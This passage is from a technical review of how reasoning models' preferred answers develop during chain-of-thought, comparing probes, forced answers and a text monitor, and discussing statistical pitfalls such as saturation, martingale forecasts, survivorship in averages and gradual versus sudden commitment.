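Boppana and colleagues compared an attention probe, forced answers and a text monitor on the same traces from DeepSeek-R1 and the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. The monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the partial trace and named the answer the reasoning model seemed likely to give, or returned "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign. They calculated how often each method's answer matched the model's final answer as the trace progressed.

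The monitor's delay was smaller on GPQA Diamond, where all three readouts started low and improved together, than on MMLU-Redux. To put a number on this, Boppana and colleagues measured how fast each readout's accuracy rose and averaged the difference from the monitor over the trace:

| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
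| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A value near zero means that the readouts improved at the same pace, though one may have been more accurate throughout by a constant amount. The monitor's instructions favoured "N/A" over an early guess, which probably delayed its answers and enlarged the MMLU-Redux figures. Even so, the difference between 0.417 and 0.012 is large for the same model and monitor. In diffusion-model terms, DeepSeek-R1 often starts an easy recall question far from the midpoint, with little distance left to the decision boundary.

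The probe also made it possible to test whether passages that read like second thoughts coincide with changes in the model's preferred answer. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe began with at least 90% confidence in the final answer and never fell below that level. These traces contained about 2 instances of backtracking, reconsideration or sudden realisation per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3 and 9.6. Such passages are therefore more common when the preference is unsettled, but their timing does not reliably show when it changes. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a 20-point shift in the probe, but this was not true on GPQA Diamond, and other choices of window and threshold changed the pattern substantially.

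Boppana and colleagues then used the probe to stop DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence. This saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, they report savings of 33% with no loss of accuracy. The confidence threshold is a bound in the full sense, since the first crossing ends the process, but the researchers imposed it from outside. The stopping rule for δ did no better than guessing, plausibly because δ had not been calibrated. The probe's confidence was well calibrated because training on many partial traces had taught it how often a given pattern of activations precedes each final answer.

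The readouts could also move in opposite directions. In two smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, forced answers matched the final answer less often in the second half of the trace, while the probe's accuracy rose. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the forced answers may have relied too heavily on whatever step the model was working on. Ending the reasoning abruptly also puts a model in a situation it would not have produced itself. An accumulator fitted to the forced answers could drift away from the final answer late in the trace, while one fitted to the probe would drift towards it.

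### From probabilities to log-odds

If p is the probability of one answer and the only alternative has the rest, the log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)). Suppose a model reasons about the train question with only two options, and a readout gives these probabilities for 16:15:

| Trace cut after | Probability of 16:15 | Change in percentage points | Log-odds | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 tokens | 50% | | 0 | |
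| 40 tokens | 90% | +40 | 2.20 | +2.20 |
| 80 tokens | 99% | +9 | 4.60 | +2.40 |
| 120 tokens | 99.9% | +0.9 | 6.91 | +2.31 |

The log-odds change in three steps of almost the same size, but most of the change in probability happens in the first 40 tokens. Probabilities flatten near 0 and 100%, which is called saturation, so a researcher who fitted a constant drift to the raw probabilities would wrongly conclude that evidence had stopped accumulating.

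Converting to log-odds removes the flattening but magnifies small errors when the probability is near 0% or 100%. Reading 99.8% when the true value is 99.9% changes the log-odds by 0.69, while the same 0.1-point error at 50% changes them by 0.004. Noise in the readout would therefore seem to grow as the model became more confident, and could be mistaken for noise in the accumulation during fitting. Rounding is worse, because rounding 99.96% to 100% makes the log-odds infinite.

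The usual remedy is to set a minimum probability, but this can create a false bound. If the software records no probability below 0.1%, the log-odds can never exceed 6.91. A path that is still climbing will reach that level and stay there, just as it would at an absorbing bound. Boppana and colleagues recorded the scores of answer letters only if they were among the 20 likeliest next tokens. This hardly matters for identifying the favoured answer, but it discards the readings in which one answer is furthest ahead. Some models, such as Gemma 3 27B, also limit the size of their own output scores. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, Gemma's limit caused all their measures of mismatch to fall into a single category at every threshold they tried. Researchers who want increments should save the full log-probabilities and leave out readings at a known limit.

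Probabilities also have to be converted to log-odds before averaging. Two traces at 50% and 99.9% have an average probability of 75%, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.1, but their average log-odds are 3.5. Very large log-odds can dominate a fit. In Zhang and colleagues' main template, the average margin just before the verdict was about 20, or odds of several hundred million to one. A curve fitted by least squares would mostly reflect those last few tokens, where the text has already made the verdict obvious.

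With four options, the researcher must also decide which answers to compare. If 16:15 has 60%, 16:05 has 30% and the other two share 10%, the log-odds of 16:15 are 0.69 against its closest rival and 0.41 against all the others combined. If the model ruled out 15:35, the second figure would change but the first might not. When a user suggests 16:05, it is natural to compare 16:15 with 16:05, provided that the other two answers stay unlikely.

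### Dependence on wording

A readout based on the model's own probabilities depends on which phrases or letters it compares. Zhang and colleagues repeated their scoring with bare labels such as "yes" instead of complete answer lines. The two versions of δ had correlations of at least 0.994, but in one condition they favoured different answers at 11% of positions. They are most likely to disagree when δ is near zero, which is where a starting point or a change of preference has to be measured.

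Forcing texts raise the same concern. Ballon and colleagues got similar results whether they forced their Qwen3 models to answer with a sentence about the user's limited time or by closing the reasoning without comment. A formatting command that draws a box around the answer had a larger effect. Qwen3-8B used it in 27% of its traces, and this pushed its forced answers towards the letter A. Accuracy fell over the last 10% of the trace, although the reasoning had not suddenly become worse.

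This kind of error can look like a psychological bias. A constant preference for the letter A adds the same amount to every reading, which would appear in a fitted model as a shifted starting point. A preference for A that grows along the trace, as in Qwen3-8B, would look like drift. If the user's suggestion were option A, either could be mistaken for an effect of social pressure. Shuffling the options between letters and averaging over several forcing texts would remove much of the problem but require more runs.

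### Information that the model may not use

A probe or lens can find information that has no effect on the answer. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) gave Gemma-3-4B a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. With the Jacobian lens, they could read "Texas" both at the word "Dallas" and, in higher layers, at the last word of the prompt. They then replaced the state with another one in the activations for a set of similar questions. This produced the new state's capital in 92% of cases when they made the change at the city's name, but in at most 8% when they made it at the last word, although the state was just as readable there.

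Zhang and colleagues tried a comparable intervention on δ, shifting the activations at the current token along the direction that best predicted δ. At the strongest setting, δ moved the intended way in 68% of cases, but by only 0.115 on average, compared with a typical margin of 2.58. The favoured answer changed in 1.6% of cases, and no written answers changed in a small test. The attention heads that best predicted δ had no more influence on it than randomly chosen heads.

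Li and colleagues obtained larger effects by removing the direction of the answer token from the activations. This switched answers between right and wrong in up to 38% of cases in 7-billion-parameter models, and in 55% of cases for one 32-billion-parameter model tested on 20 questions from a planning task. On GPQA Diamond, answers switched in no more than 10% of cases. However, they chose the intervention strength that changed the answer's probability most, and some of the resulting text broke down into repeated fragments of a word. Part of the effect may therefore come from general damage to the model's ability to produce text.

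This matters for an accumulator because the equation assumes that a change in x changes the chance of each outcome. A readout that predicts the answer without influencing it could still describe the path well, but a researcher couldn't conclude that shifting the readout by some amount, as a user's remark might, would bring the model that much closer to the other answer.

Log-odds from forced answers are probably the best starting point for a fit, since they need no training and come from the same network that gives the final answer. An attention probe on the same traces would show which features of the path appear with both methods. The two methods can disagree because a forced answer measures the current answer, while a probe trained on final answers predicts the final one. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), for 67% of questions about future events, the answer a model gave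 when forced to skip its reasoning matched its most common answer after reasoning. For the other third, a readout at the start could have measured the current answer accurately and still failed to match the final one.

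## The answer favoured now and the forecast of the final answer

In the train example, the forced answer after 80 tokens was 16:05, because the model had just made a slip. This is the current answer, the one the model would give if stopped now. The forecast is the probability, given the trace so far, of each final answer the model might give if it continues. If the model continued from that point a hundred times, it might catch the slip and end with 16:15 in 90 of those runs, so the forecast probability of 16:15 would be 90%.

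Measurements of the answer favoured now and the forecast of the final answer can differ widely. Wang and Zhu (2026, *The Detection-Extraction Gap*) cut reasoning traces on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, after 10% of their length. From each cut, they forced the model to answer once and also let it continue freely eight times. With Qwen3-32B, at least three-quarters of the continuations were correct on 70% of the problems, but the forced answer was correct on only 34%. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 92% and 22%. When the problem was to calculate 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, all eight of Qwen's continuations reached −50, but its forced answer was 50.

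Wang and Zhu conclude that models know the answer before they can say it. But a model that continues from partial reasoning also does the rest of the calculation. GPT-OSS-120B solved 96% of these problems from scratch, so it would probably succeed about as often when continuing from an early cut, even if its activations did not yet encode the answer at all. A high early forecast therefore shows that the outcome is predictable, but doesn't show that the model has already settled it.

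### Estimating the forecast from fresh continuations

A fresh continuation is a new completion sampled from the same prefix of a trace. If n out of N continuations end in an answer, the estimated forecast for that answer is n/N. The estimate is right on average, with a standard error of

√(F(1 − F)/N)

where F is the true forecast. With 20 continuations and a true forecast of 50%, the standard error is 11 percentage points, and about 96% of readings will fall between 30% and 70%. At a true forecast of 90%, the standard error is 7 points. Even if all 20 continuations agree, the true forecast could plausibly be as low as 86%, and the estimated log-odds are infinite. Wang and Zhu state that eight continuations give an estimate within 25 points of the truth at least 91% of the time. The inequality they cite guarantees only 26% for eight continuations and 84% for 20, although actual errors are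 usually smaller than such guarantees allow.

Changes in the forecast are harder to measure than its level, because each change is the difference between two estimates that both contain errors. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) estimated the forecast over all answers every 16 tokens, from 16 continuations each time, and added up the changes to measure how far each trace had moved. If the true forecast stayed at 50% for each of two answers, sampling error alone would add about 14 percentage points to that total at every step.

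Sampling error can also make changes look predictable. Suppose the true forecast is always 50% and one batch of continuations gives 70%. The next batch will give 50% on average, so high estimates tend to be followed by lower ones. A researcher can avoid this by sampling two batches at the same point, one to classify the trace as high or low and the other as the baseline for measuring the change.

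Sampling 20 continuations every 100 tokens of a 5,000-token trace takes about 2.5 million tokens, 500 times the length of the trace. The result depends on the rules for continuing. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin sampled continuations from 12 points where a small model's current answer was correct but its original trace ended in a wrong one. Under the original token limit, with a forced answer if the model ran out of tokens, 50% of the continuations ended correctly. In an earlier run with a different limit and no forced answer, only 16% did, largely because 76% never reached an answer.

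### Why an exact forecast has no drift

Zhou, Rong and Lin contrast "commitment" in their sense, which concerns the current answer, with the "verdict", the forecast that the final answer will be correct. Their central result is that an exact forecast is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value:

E[F(t + 1) | text up to t] = F(t)

Suppose the forecast gives 16:15 a 50% chance of being the final answer, and the model is equally likely to write either of two sentences next. If the first would raise the forecast to 70%, the second must lower it to 30%, because half of all the continuations end in 16:15. The current forecast already includes any rise that could be predicted from the text so far. The result requires only that the sampling rules stay fixed, so it holds for right and wrong answers, and for models that reason badly or defer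 to the user.

The current answer can change predictably. If C(t) is the probability that it is correct, each change consists of an expected part, b(t), and a surprise that averages to zero. Since the current answer and the final answer coincide at the end of the trace,

C(t) − F(t) = −(expected sum of all remaining b)

The forecast alone is not enough to tell whether continuing a trace will improve its accuracy. If the final answer is forecast to have a 50% chance of being right and the current answer has a 75% chance, continuing will lower accuracy by 25 percentage points on average. Another trace might have the same forecast but a current answer with only a 25% chance of being right, and continuing would raise accuracy by 25 points.

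An accumulator contains both the answer favoured now and a forecast of the final answer. In the drift-diffusion model, x is the current evidence. The forecast F(x) is the probability of eventually reaching the upper bound from x, found by replacing za with x in the earlier formula for P. *A martingale analysis of first passage times of time-dependent Wiener diffusion models* (2015) notes that the term containing x, e^(−2vx/s²), is a martingale even though x drifts, and *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data* (2016) derives the choice probability from a martingale of this kind. In the baseline example, the midpoint x = 1 favours neither answer, but the forecast for 16:15 is 73% because future drift favours it. From there, x reaches 1.5 before 0.5 in 62% of runs, so the average of x rises to 1.12. The forecast becomes 90% in those runs and 46% in the others, so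 its average remains 73%.

A researcher who used the exact forecast as x would therefore find no drift in its probabilities, whatever the model was doing. This would be especially misleading under social pressure. Suppose the remark "I think it's 16:05" lowers the share of traces ending in 16:15 from 90% to 60%. The forecast before the first token of reasoning is then already 60%, whether the remark shifts the starting point, biases the drift or lowers a bound, so all three effects would look like a shifted starting point.

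Converting the forecast to log-odds creates the opposite problem. A forecast of 80% might move to 90% or 70% with equal chance, so its average stays at 80%. But the log-odds go from 1.39 to either 2.20 or 0.85, which average 1.52. The log-odds of whichever answer is ahead therefore tend to rise, and someone fitting a model could mistake this rise for accumulating evidence.

Probes trained on final answers estimate the forecast, but their estimates may drift if the probes lose information. Zhou, Rong and Lin give an example in which an early clue is right 80% of the time. A probe that reads only the current position could correctly give 80% when the clue appears and 50% once it is out of view. Both readings are well calibrated, but the fall is predictable. An exact forecast from the whole history would stay at 80%. In experiments, they found that probes for the final answer changed about as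 predictably as probes for the current answer, but could not establish whether lost information or probe error was responsible. Drift in a probe's output is therefore weak evidence of accumulation.

Some evidence suggests that the preference models express drifts as they reason. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) had a second model rate, from 0 to 1, the belief expressed at successive steps of a chain of thought. They tested whether each rating predicted the next change in rating. In 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and type of question, higher ratings tended to precede larger increases. The effect per step was small. On average, a rating 0.1 higher preceded a change about 0.004 higher for questions about future events and 0.01 higher for value-laden questions. He and colleagues interpret this pattern as a departure from rational belief updating. It doesn't contradict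 the martingale result, because the ratings measure a current belief rather than the forecast of the final answer. The pattern resembles an accumulator in which an early lead reinforces itself.

### Sorting traces by their final answer

A common way to plot such data is to average the traces that end in one answer separately from the rest. This produces apparent drift even in a forecast that has none. Take 1,000 traces with a forecast of 50% for 16:15. After the next sentence, 500 are at 70% and 500 at 30%. Of the first group, 350 will end in 16:15, and of the second, 150. The average next forecast among these 500 traces is

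(350 × 0.7 + 150 × 0.3) / 500 = 0.58

After one step, the average forecast is 0.58 among the traces that end in the forecast answer and 0.42 among those that end in another. This 16-point gap appears even though nobody could have predicted which way any single trace would move. The apparent rise in the first group equals the variance of the next forecast divided by the present forecast (0.04/0.5 = 0.08), so noisier traces seem to drift more.

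Aligning traces at the moment of commitment has a similar effect, because that moment is known only in hindsight. *Tamping Ramping*, a study of dopamine signals, reports that in simulated decisions, purely random fluctuations in dopamine averaged to a clear ramp when 1,000 runs were aligned at the threshold crossing. A smooth rise towards commitment could arise in the same way.

Grouping traces by question is different, because the question is fixed before the reasoning begins. In Wald's coin test, the log-odds rise by 0.08 per flip on average if the coin is the one that favours heads. This drift is real even though the tester can't predict its direction without knowing which coin it is. Similarly, the average current answer over all traces of the train question can drift towards 16:15, and an accumulator is a valid model of that drift. The exact forecast still has no drift within a question,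 because the question is part of the text it is based on. A fit should therefore use all the traces for a question together and account for which bound each one reaches, instead of estimating a separate drift for each final answer.

### What happens to a correct current answer

Zhou, Rong and Lin measured both quantities at the same points. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, and forced an answer every 512 tokens on MATH-500 problems. They took the first correct forced answer in each trace, provided it came within 2,048 tokens, without looking at how the trace ended. This gave 379 points, and they sampled four continuations from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). At 348 of the points, all four continuations kept the correct answer.

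Losses were much more common at the 12 points from traces that had originally ended wrong, where only 47.9% of the new continuations were correct, compared with 98.0% elsewhere. Measured at those 12 points alone, the loss from continuing would have been about 52 percentage points instead of 3.6. The difference also suggests that one drift for all questions would fit poorly, because the drift should keep the correct answer on most questions but lead away from it on a few.

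*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger loss. In five models that reason about images, stopping at the first correct forced answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on average. The largest gain that Zhou, Rong and Lin found from ideal stopping was 2.5 points. The two studies used different models, questions and methods. Caldarella and colleagues forced an answer after every line and compared the first correct one with the trace's final answer. A trace that switches evenly between two answers will probably give the right one at some point and still end wrong half the time, even if further reasoning doesn't tend to make the answer worse. Sampling fresh continuations would distinguish such chance reversals from a systematic loss.

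Zhou, Rong and Lin also tried to push the model away from correct answers. At 90 of the 379 points, they inserted a sentence in which the model appeared to notice an error in its reasoning and named a wrong answer as correct. When forced to answer immediately afterwards, the model was correct in only 32.2% of cases and repeated the inserted answer in 64.4%. But when it continued reasoning, it reached the correct answer in 93.6% of cases, compared with 94.4% without the sentence. After a similar sentence that expressed doubt but named no answer, 91.7% of forced answers were correct, so the drop in forced accuracy seems to have come from naming a wrong answer.

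The inserted sentence reversed most forced answers but changed the forecast by less than a point, which is a problem for treating forced answers as x. In the baseline accumulator, pushing x from 1.5 down to 0.5 cuts the forecast from 90% to 46%. The forced answer may have repeated the latest text while the preference that guides the reasoning hardly moved. Alternatively, x may have moved, but a strong drift brought it back before it reached a distant bound. Recovery of this kind would take extra tokens, so the length of the continuations could help to distinguish the two explanations. In experiments on social pressure, a forced answer taken just after someone's opinion may greatly exaggerate the opinion's lasting effect.

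The current answer is still the better candidate for x, because it can have the drift that the accumulation model is supposed to explain. Once the parameters are estimated from forced answers, F(x) predicts what share of continuations from any given point should end in each answer, so continuations can test the fit. If the prediction fails, the fitted curve may describe the forced answers but not how the reasoning model reaches its final answer.

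### Averages over unfinished traces

Another common plot shows the accuracy of forced answers at each token count among the traces still running. This accuracy often falls late in the reasoning, which can happen even when no answer gets worse, because finished traces leave the average. Suppose ten traces are running at 2,000 tokens, and six have the right answer. Five of those six then finish, leaving one right and four wrong. If one of the wrong answers then becomes correct, accuracy among the unfinished traces has still fallen from 60% to 40%. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes a rise and fall in accuracy with reasoning length as evidence that models can reason for too long, but a change in which traces are still running can also cause a fall.

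Zhou, Rong and Lin separate the two effects by comparing the traces that reach each later point with the same traces at the previous one. The remaining change comes from which traces have finished. The table gives changes in percentage points on MATH-500:

| Model and token range | All traces still running | Same traces compared | Change in which traces remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, 2,048 to 4,096 | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
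| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, 2,048 to 4,096 | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B, 2,048 to 4,096 | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, 2,048 to 4,096 | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, 4,096 to 16,384 | −28.6 | +7.9 | −36.5 |

The traces that kept going improved in every row, though in the last one the confidence interval includes a small decline. The selection arises partly because models write more on harder problems, as *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found, so the unfinished traces increasingly come from hard questions. These results cover only mathematics, models of up to 8 billion parameters, and reasoning that the model ends itself. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), accuracy fell from 87.3% to 70.3% when the researchers repeatedly prompted a model to keep thinking, which lengthened its reasoning from an average of 1,100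 tokens to about 16,000. The forecast may also differ when reasoning is extended this way.

For an accumulator, averaging over unfinished traces can hide the drift almost completely. In the baseline example, x starts at 1 and every run has the same drift of 0.5 per unit of time. Runs that reach either bound leave the average, and the mean of x among the remaining runs rises only to about 1.09 and stays there. A researcher who saw that curve might infer that evidence had stopped arriving or was leaking away. To avoid this mistake, a fit has to include every trace up to its end and treat its end time as data. Traces cut off by a token limit should count as undecided at the cutoff, because their eventual answer and finishing time are unknown.

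## Whether the answer is reached gradually or in one step

In an accumulator model, the preference for an answer reaches its bound through many small changes. In the main rival account, a trace shows no clear preference until one sentence settles the question, and the preference then jumps to its final level. The difference matters under social pressure because a monitor could notice a biased answer building up gradually and intervene partway through. With a single jump, there is no intermediate stage to notice, and a user's opinion can only affect when the jump happens and which answer it favours.

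### Why averages cannot decide

Averaging across traces can make sudden jumps look like a gradual rise. Suppose there are ten traces of the train question, each 1,000 tokens long, in which only 16:15 and 16:05 are plausible. In every trace, the log-odds of 16:15 stay at 0 until a single sentence raises them to 4, a probability of 98%. That sentence comes at 100 tokens in one trace, at 200 in another, and so on up to 1,000. The average log-odds therefore rise by 0.4 every 100 tokens, from 0.4 after the first 100 to 4 at the end.

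An accumulator with a drift of 0.4 per 100 tokens has the same average as the ten jumping traces, and it can also have the same spread. Suppose the accumulated log-odds are a true log-likelihood ratio, so that the noise variance is twice the drift. Ignoring bounds, their mean and standard deviation after 500 tokens are both 2. The same is true of the jumping traces, five of which are at 0 and five at 4.

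### Tests on single traces

At 500 tokens, the distributions differ in shape. About 38% of the accumulating traces have log-odds between 1 and 3, but none of the jumping traces do. A researcher can therefore plot the readouts of many traces at one fixed position and see whether they form one peak or two. Bounds complicate this test because accumulating traces that have reached a bound collect there and form another peak. The best evidence for a jump is an absence of readouts between the peaks at a position where many traces are still undecided.

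Another test divides the largest change in a trace by the second largest. If the trace contains one clean jump, the other changes are only measurement noise, so the ratio is very high. In 50 random steps drawn from a normal distribution, the largest rise averages 2.2 standard deviations and the second largest 1.9, so the ratio is only about 1.2.

Researchers can also shift the traces so that their largest changes coincide, and then average them. If the traces jump cleanly, the average is flat before and after a single jump. But aligning traces by their largest change creates a jump even in pure noise. If we align many random walks of 50 steps each, the average shows a jump of 2.2 standard deviations with almost flat stretches on either side. Alignment is therefore informative only when the result is compared with simulated accumulators aligned the same way.

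### One sentence that settles a mathematics problem

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* provides the clearest evidence for a jump. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on questions from MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. They forced the model to answer after every sentence of its reasoning and recorded the answer and the model's confidence. They then rescaled confidence so that 0 is the level without any reasoning and 1 is the level after the full trace. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence.

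For GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, most of the rescaled confidences were close to 0 or 1. Across 3,119 traces, the median ratio of the largest rise in confidence to the second largest was 4.6 (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 4.9), far above the 1.2 expected from random steps. The position of the boundary depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13–23% of the tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43–68%.

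Traces often contained earlier jumps as well as the final one. In about 41% of GPT-OSS-20B's MATH-500 traces, the model had confidently favoured a different answer at some earlier sentence. Different traces of the same problem tended to pass through the same wrong answers. Scalena and colleagues describe their confidence measure in two ways. In the main text it is the highest probability of any first token, and in an appendix it is the probability of the final answer's first token. If the appendix is right, a jump to an answer other than the final one would not count as a rise, so the ratio of 4.6 would show that the final answer arrives abruptly, but not that the trace contains only one jump.

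They also tested whether the text before the boundary affects the answer more than the text after it. In GPT-OSS-20B's traces on AIME 2025, they changed some of the numbers by up to 5 in either direction, then forced the model to answer. When they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed 20% of its numbers, the model still gave its original answer 61% of the time. When they kept the whole trace and changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it gave that answer 95% of the time. When they changed half the numbers instead, the rates were 27% and 72%, respectively.

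This is good evidence that the reasoning before the boundary contributes to the answer, but it doesn't favour a jump over an accumulator, in which the evidence before the bound also determines the choice. The comparison is also uneven, because the model could still read the intact derivation when the late numbers were changed, but had no later text to recover from when the early ones were. Changing half the late numbers still altered 28% of the answers, so the text after the boundary can have some influence.

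### Other explanations for the jump

Every path has a largest rise, so the definition would find a boundary in an accumulator's path too. The case for a jump depends on the two clusters and the ratio of 4.6, and saturation can produce both. Suppose the log-odds of the final answer climb in five equal steps:

| Log-odds | Probability | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| −7.5 | 0.06% | |
| −4.5 | 1.1% | 1 |
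| −1.5 | 18% | 17 |
| 1.5 | 82% | 64 |
| 4.5 | 98.9% | 17 |
| 7.5 | 99.94% | 1 |

The largest rise is 3.7 times the second largest, and four of the six readings are within about a point of 0% or 100%. A researcher who saw only the probabilities would probably call this a jump. Scalena and colleagues analysed probabilities and do not discuss this problem. They varied the confidence threshold that separates a guess from no guess, but that does not test the effect of the probability scale. Saturation could make a ramp that lasts a few sentences look like a jump, but not a steady climb through a long trace. If the same climb took 30 equal steps, the two largest rises would both be 12 points and the ratio would be 1.

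The preference could also change gradually within a sentence. In a 20-token sentence, it could change a little at each token and still look like a jump when measured only at the end. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that commitment may happen mid-sentence, and expect that finer cuts would move some boundaries earlier. They treat this as a limit on how precisely they can locate the boundary, but it also leaves open whether the change is abrupt. Token-by-token scores, which Zhang and colleagues used on short templates, could distinguish a gradual change from an abrupt one.

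In mathematics, the result also often appears in a single line. A model that has correctly added the hours in the train question has made progress, but it can't name 16:15 until it adds the minutes. The answer to Li and colleagues' inequality likewise appeared in a single step under the logit lens. The forced answer can therefore change abruptly even when the model has progressed steadily. Scalena and colleagues do not consider this explanation. Multiple-choice questions would be a better test, because evidence can favour or eliminate an option before the calculation is complete. Scalena and colleagues' data include such questions, from GPQA Diamond, but they report the two clusters and the ratio only for GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500.

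The selection of traces limits how far the result applies. Scalena and colleagues discarded traces in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, or in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 50 percentage points. They acknowledge that this favours problems where reasoning helps. The filter removes traces that begin with a strong preference, such as DeepSeek-R1's on easy recall questions, and many that end undecided. It can still keep traces in which confidence rises gradually. Experiments on social pressure often use questions that the model can already answer, so many of their traces would have failed this filter.

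### Gradual choices and late commitment in other tasks

The same model, GPT-OSS-20B, appears to decide more gradually in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. Okcu, Wang and colleagues had it move through a text-based grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each turn it reasoned and then chose one of four moves. They made the model choose a move about every 20 tokens of reasoning, which gave 98,310 readings from 1,276 decisions. The average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The chance that its most probable move would change by the next reading fell from 13.3% in the first tenth to 1.9% in the last quarter.

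Okcu and colleagues call this a gradual process rather than a sharp transition, but both figures are averages over many decisions, and traces that jump at different times would produce the same smooth curves. The number of changes in each trace is more informative. Traces averaged six changes before commitment, so most probably did not go from no preference to a final one in a single jump, although a series of jumps remains possible. Even when the favoured move had a probability above 90%, the model later favoured another move at least once in 8.9% of cases, so a bound at 90% would not be absorbing.

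They also inserted a sentence into the reasoning which claimed that the second most likely move was correct. How often this reversed the forced choice depended on how likely the model was, at that point, to give its eventual answer:

| Probability of the eventual move | Choices reversed |
|---|---|
| below 70% | 100% |
| 70–85% | 92.5% |
| 85–95% | 90.0% |
| 95% or more | 62.5% |

An accumulator would show this pattern if the sentence shifts the log-odds by a roughly constant amount, because a shift that reverses a weak preference may not be enough to reverse a strong one. But a mixture of decided and undecided traces in each row could give the same averages. The model also had to answer immediately after the inserted sentence. In experiments by Zhou, Rong and Lin, such a sentence reversed most forced answers but had almost no effect when the model continued reasoning.

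The moves also differed in probability before any reasoning. When the model ended up choosing "right", it had given that move an average probability of 66% at the start, and it committed earliest, after a median of 39% of the trace. When it chose "down", the starting probability averaged 14% and it committed latest, after a median of 61%. An accumulator that starts closer to one bound would also reach that bound sooner. But part of the difference comes from the definition of commitment, which counts the model as committed at token zero if it favours a move from the start and never abandons it.

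In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton collected 231 traces of four- and six-digit additions from three training stages of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo-3. Dalton cut each trace after every heading, sentence or arithmetic step, and at each cut made all three versions of the model answer immediately. Among traces that ended correctly, this forced answer was often right before any reasoning. Accuracy then fell sharply and recovered only near the end.

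Averages can't show whether the model reaches its answer suddenly or gradually, but this one is evidence against a constant drift, which cannot make the average fall and then rise. Dalton suggests that a partial calculation may push the model towards an intermediate result, such as the sum of one column, even though the model still has the information for the full answer. If so, forced answers would be a poor measure of the accumulated evidence in this task.

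Dalton's rule counts a trace as committed only if the forced answer is correct at every later cut. By this rule, 0–18.8% of traces had committed by the halfway point, 0–44.4% after 80% of the trace, and 40.0–84.4% at the end. The results varied with which version wrote the reasoning, which version answered and how many digits the numbers had. The strictness of the rule probably explains some of the delay. If a model has settled on the right answer with 14 cuts still to come, but each forced answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, it will pass all 14 only 49% of the time. Measuring more often would make commitment look even later.

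### Different rules, different dates

Suppose a researcher measures a trace of the train question every 100 tokens, again with only two plausible answers:

| Trace cut after | Probability of 16:15 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 tokens | 40% | |
| 100 tokens | 45% | +5 |
| 200 tokens | 85% | +40 |
| 300 tokens | 70% | −15 |
| 400 tokens | 45% | −25 |
| 500 tokens | 40% | −5 |
| 600 tokens | 55% | +15 |
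| 700 tokens | 65% | +10 |
| 800 tokens | 72% | +7 |
| 900 tokens | 83% | +11 |
| 1,000 tokens | 95% | +12 |

For this trace, it is defensible to say that the model commits early or that it commits late, depending on how commitment is defined. If commitment is the largest rise in probability, it happens at 200 tokens. If it is the last change of the favoured answer, it happens at 600 tokens. Dalton's rule also gives 600, because 16:15 is correct. Requiring the probability to stay above 80% gives 900. An absorbing bound at 80% would have ended the decision at 200 tokens, before the model went back to favouring 16:05.

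Scalena and colleagues didn't find reversals like this one. In their selected traces, confidence stayed above the midpoint of its range after the boundary. The largest rise in confidence may therefore be a reasonable marker in their data, but it could fail in traces where the model first favors a user's opinion and then corrects this as it reasons.

The disagreement also occurs in real traces. Okcu and colleagues dated the same decisions in three ways. At the median, the model first mentioned a possible move after 30% of the trace, its favoured move changed for the last time at 49%, and the probability of that move stayed above 80% from 65% of the trace onwards. In 753 decisions, they also found a sentence in which the model stated its choice as a conclusion. The favoured move had almost always settled before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens. Two studies can therefore report very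 different commitment times even if their models behave identically.

### The same dispute about neurons

Neuroscientists have argued for more than a decade over whether decisions form gradually or in one step. When monkeys judge moving dots, their neural activity shows a gradual ramp when averaged over many trials. Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, asked whether the averaging had created this ramp. They fitted two models to each of 40 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, which helps to control eye movements. In one model, the firing rate drifted noisily towards a bound. In the other, it jumped once, at a random time, from a neutral level to a high or low one.

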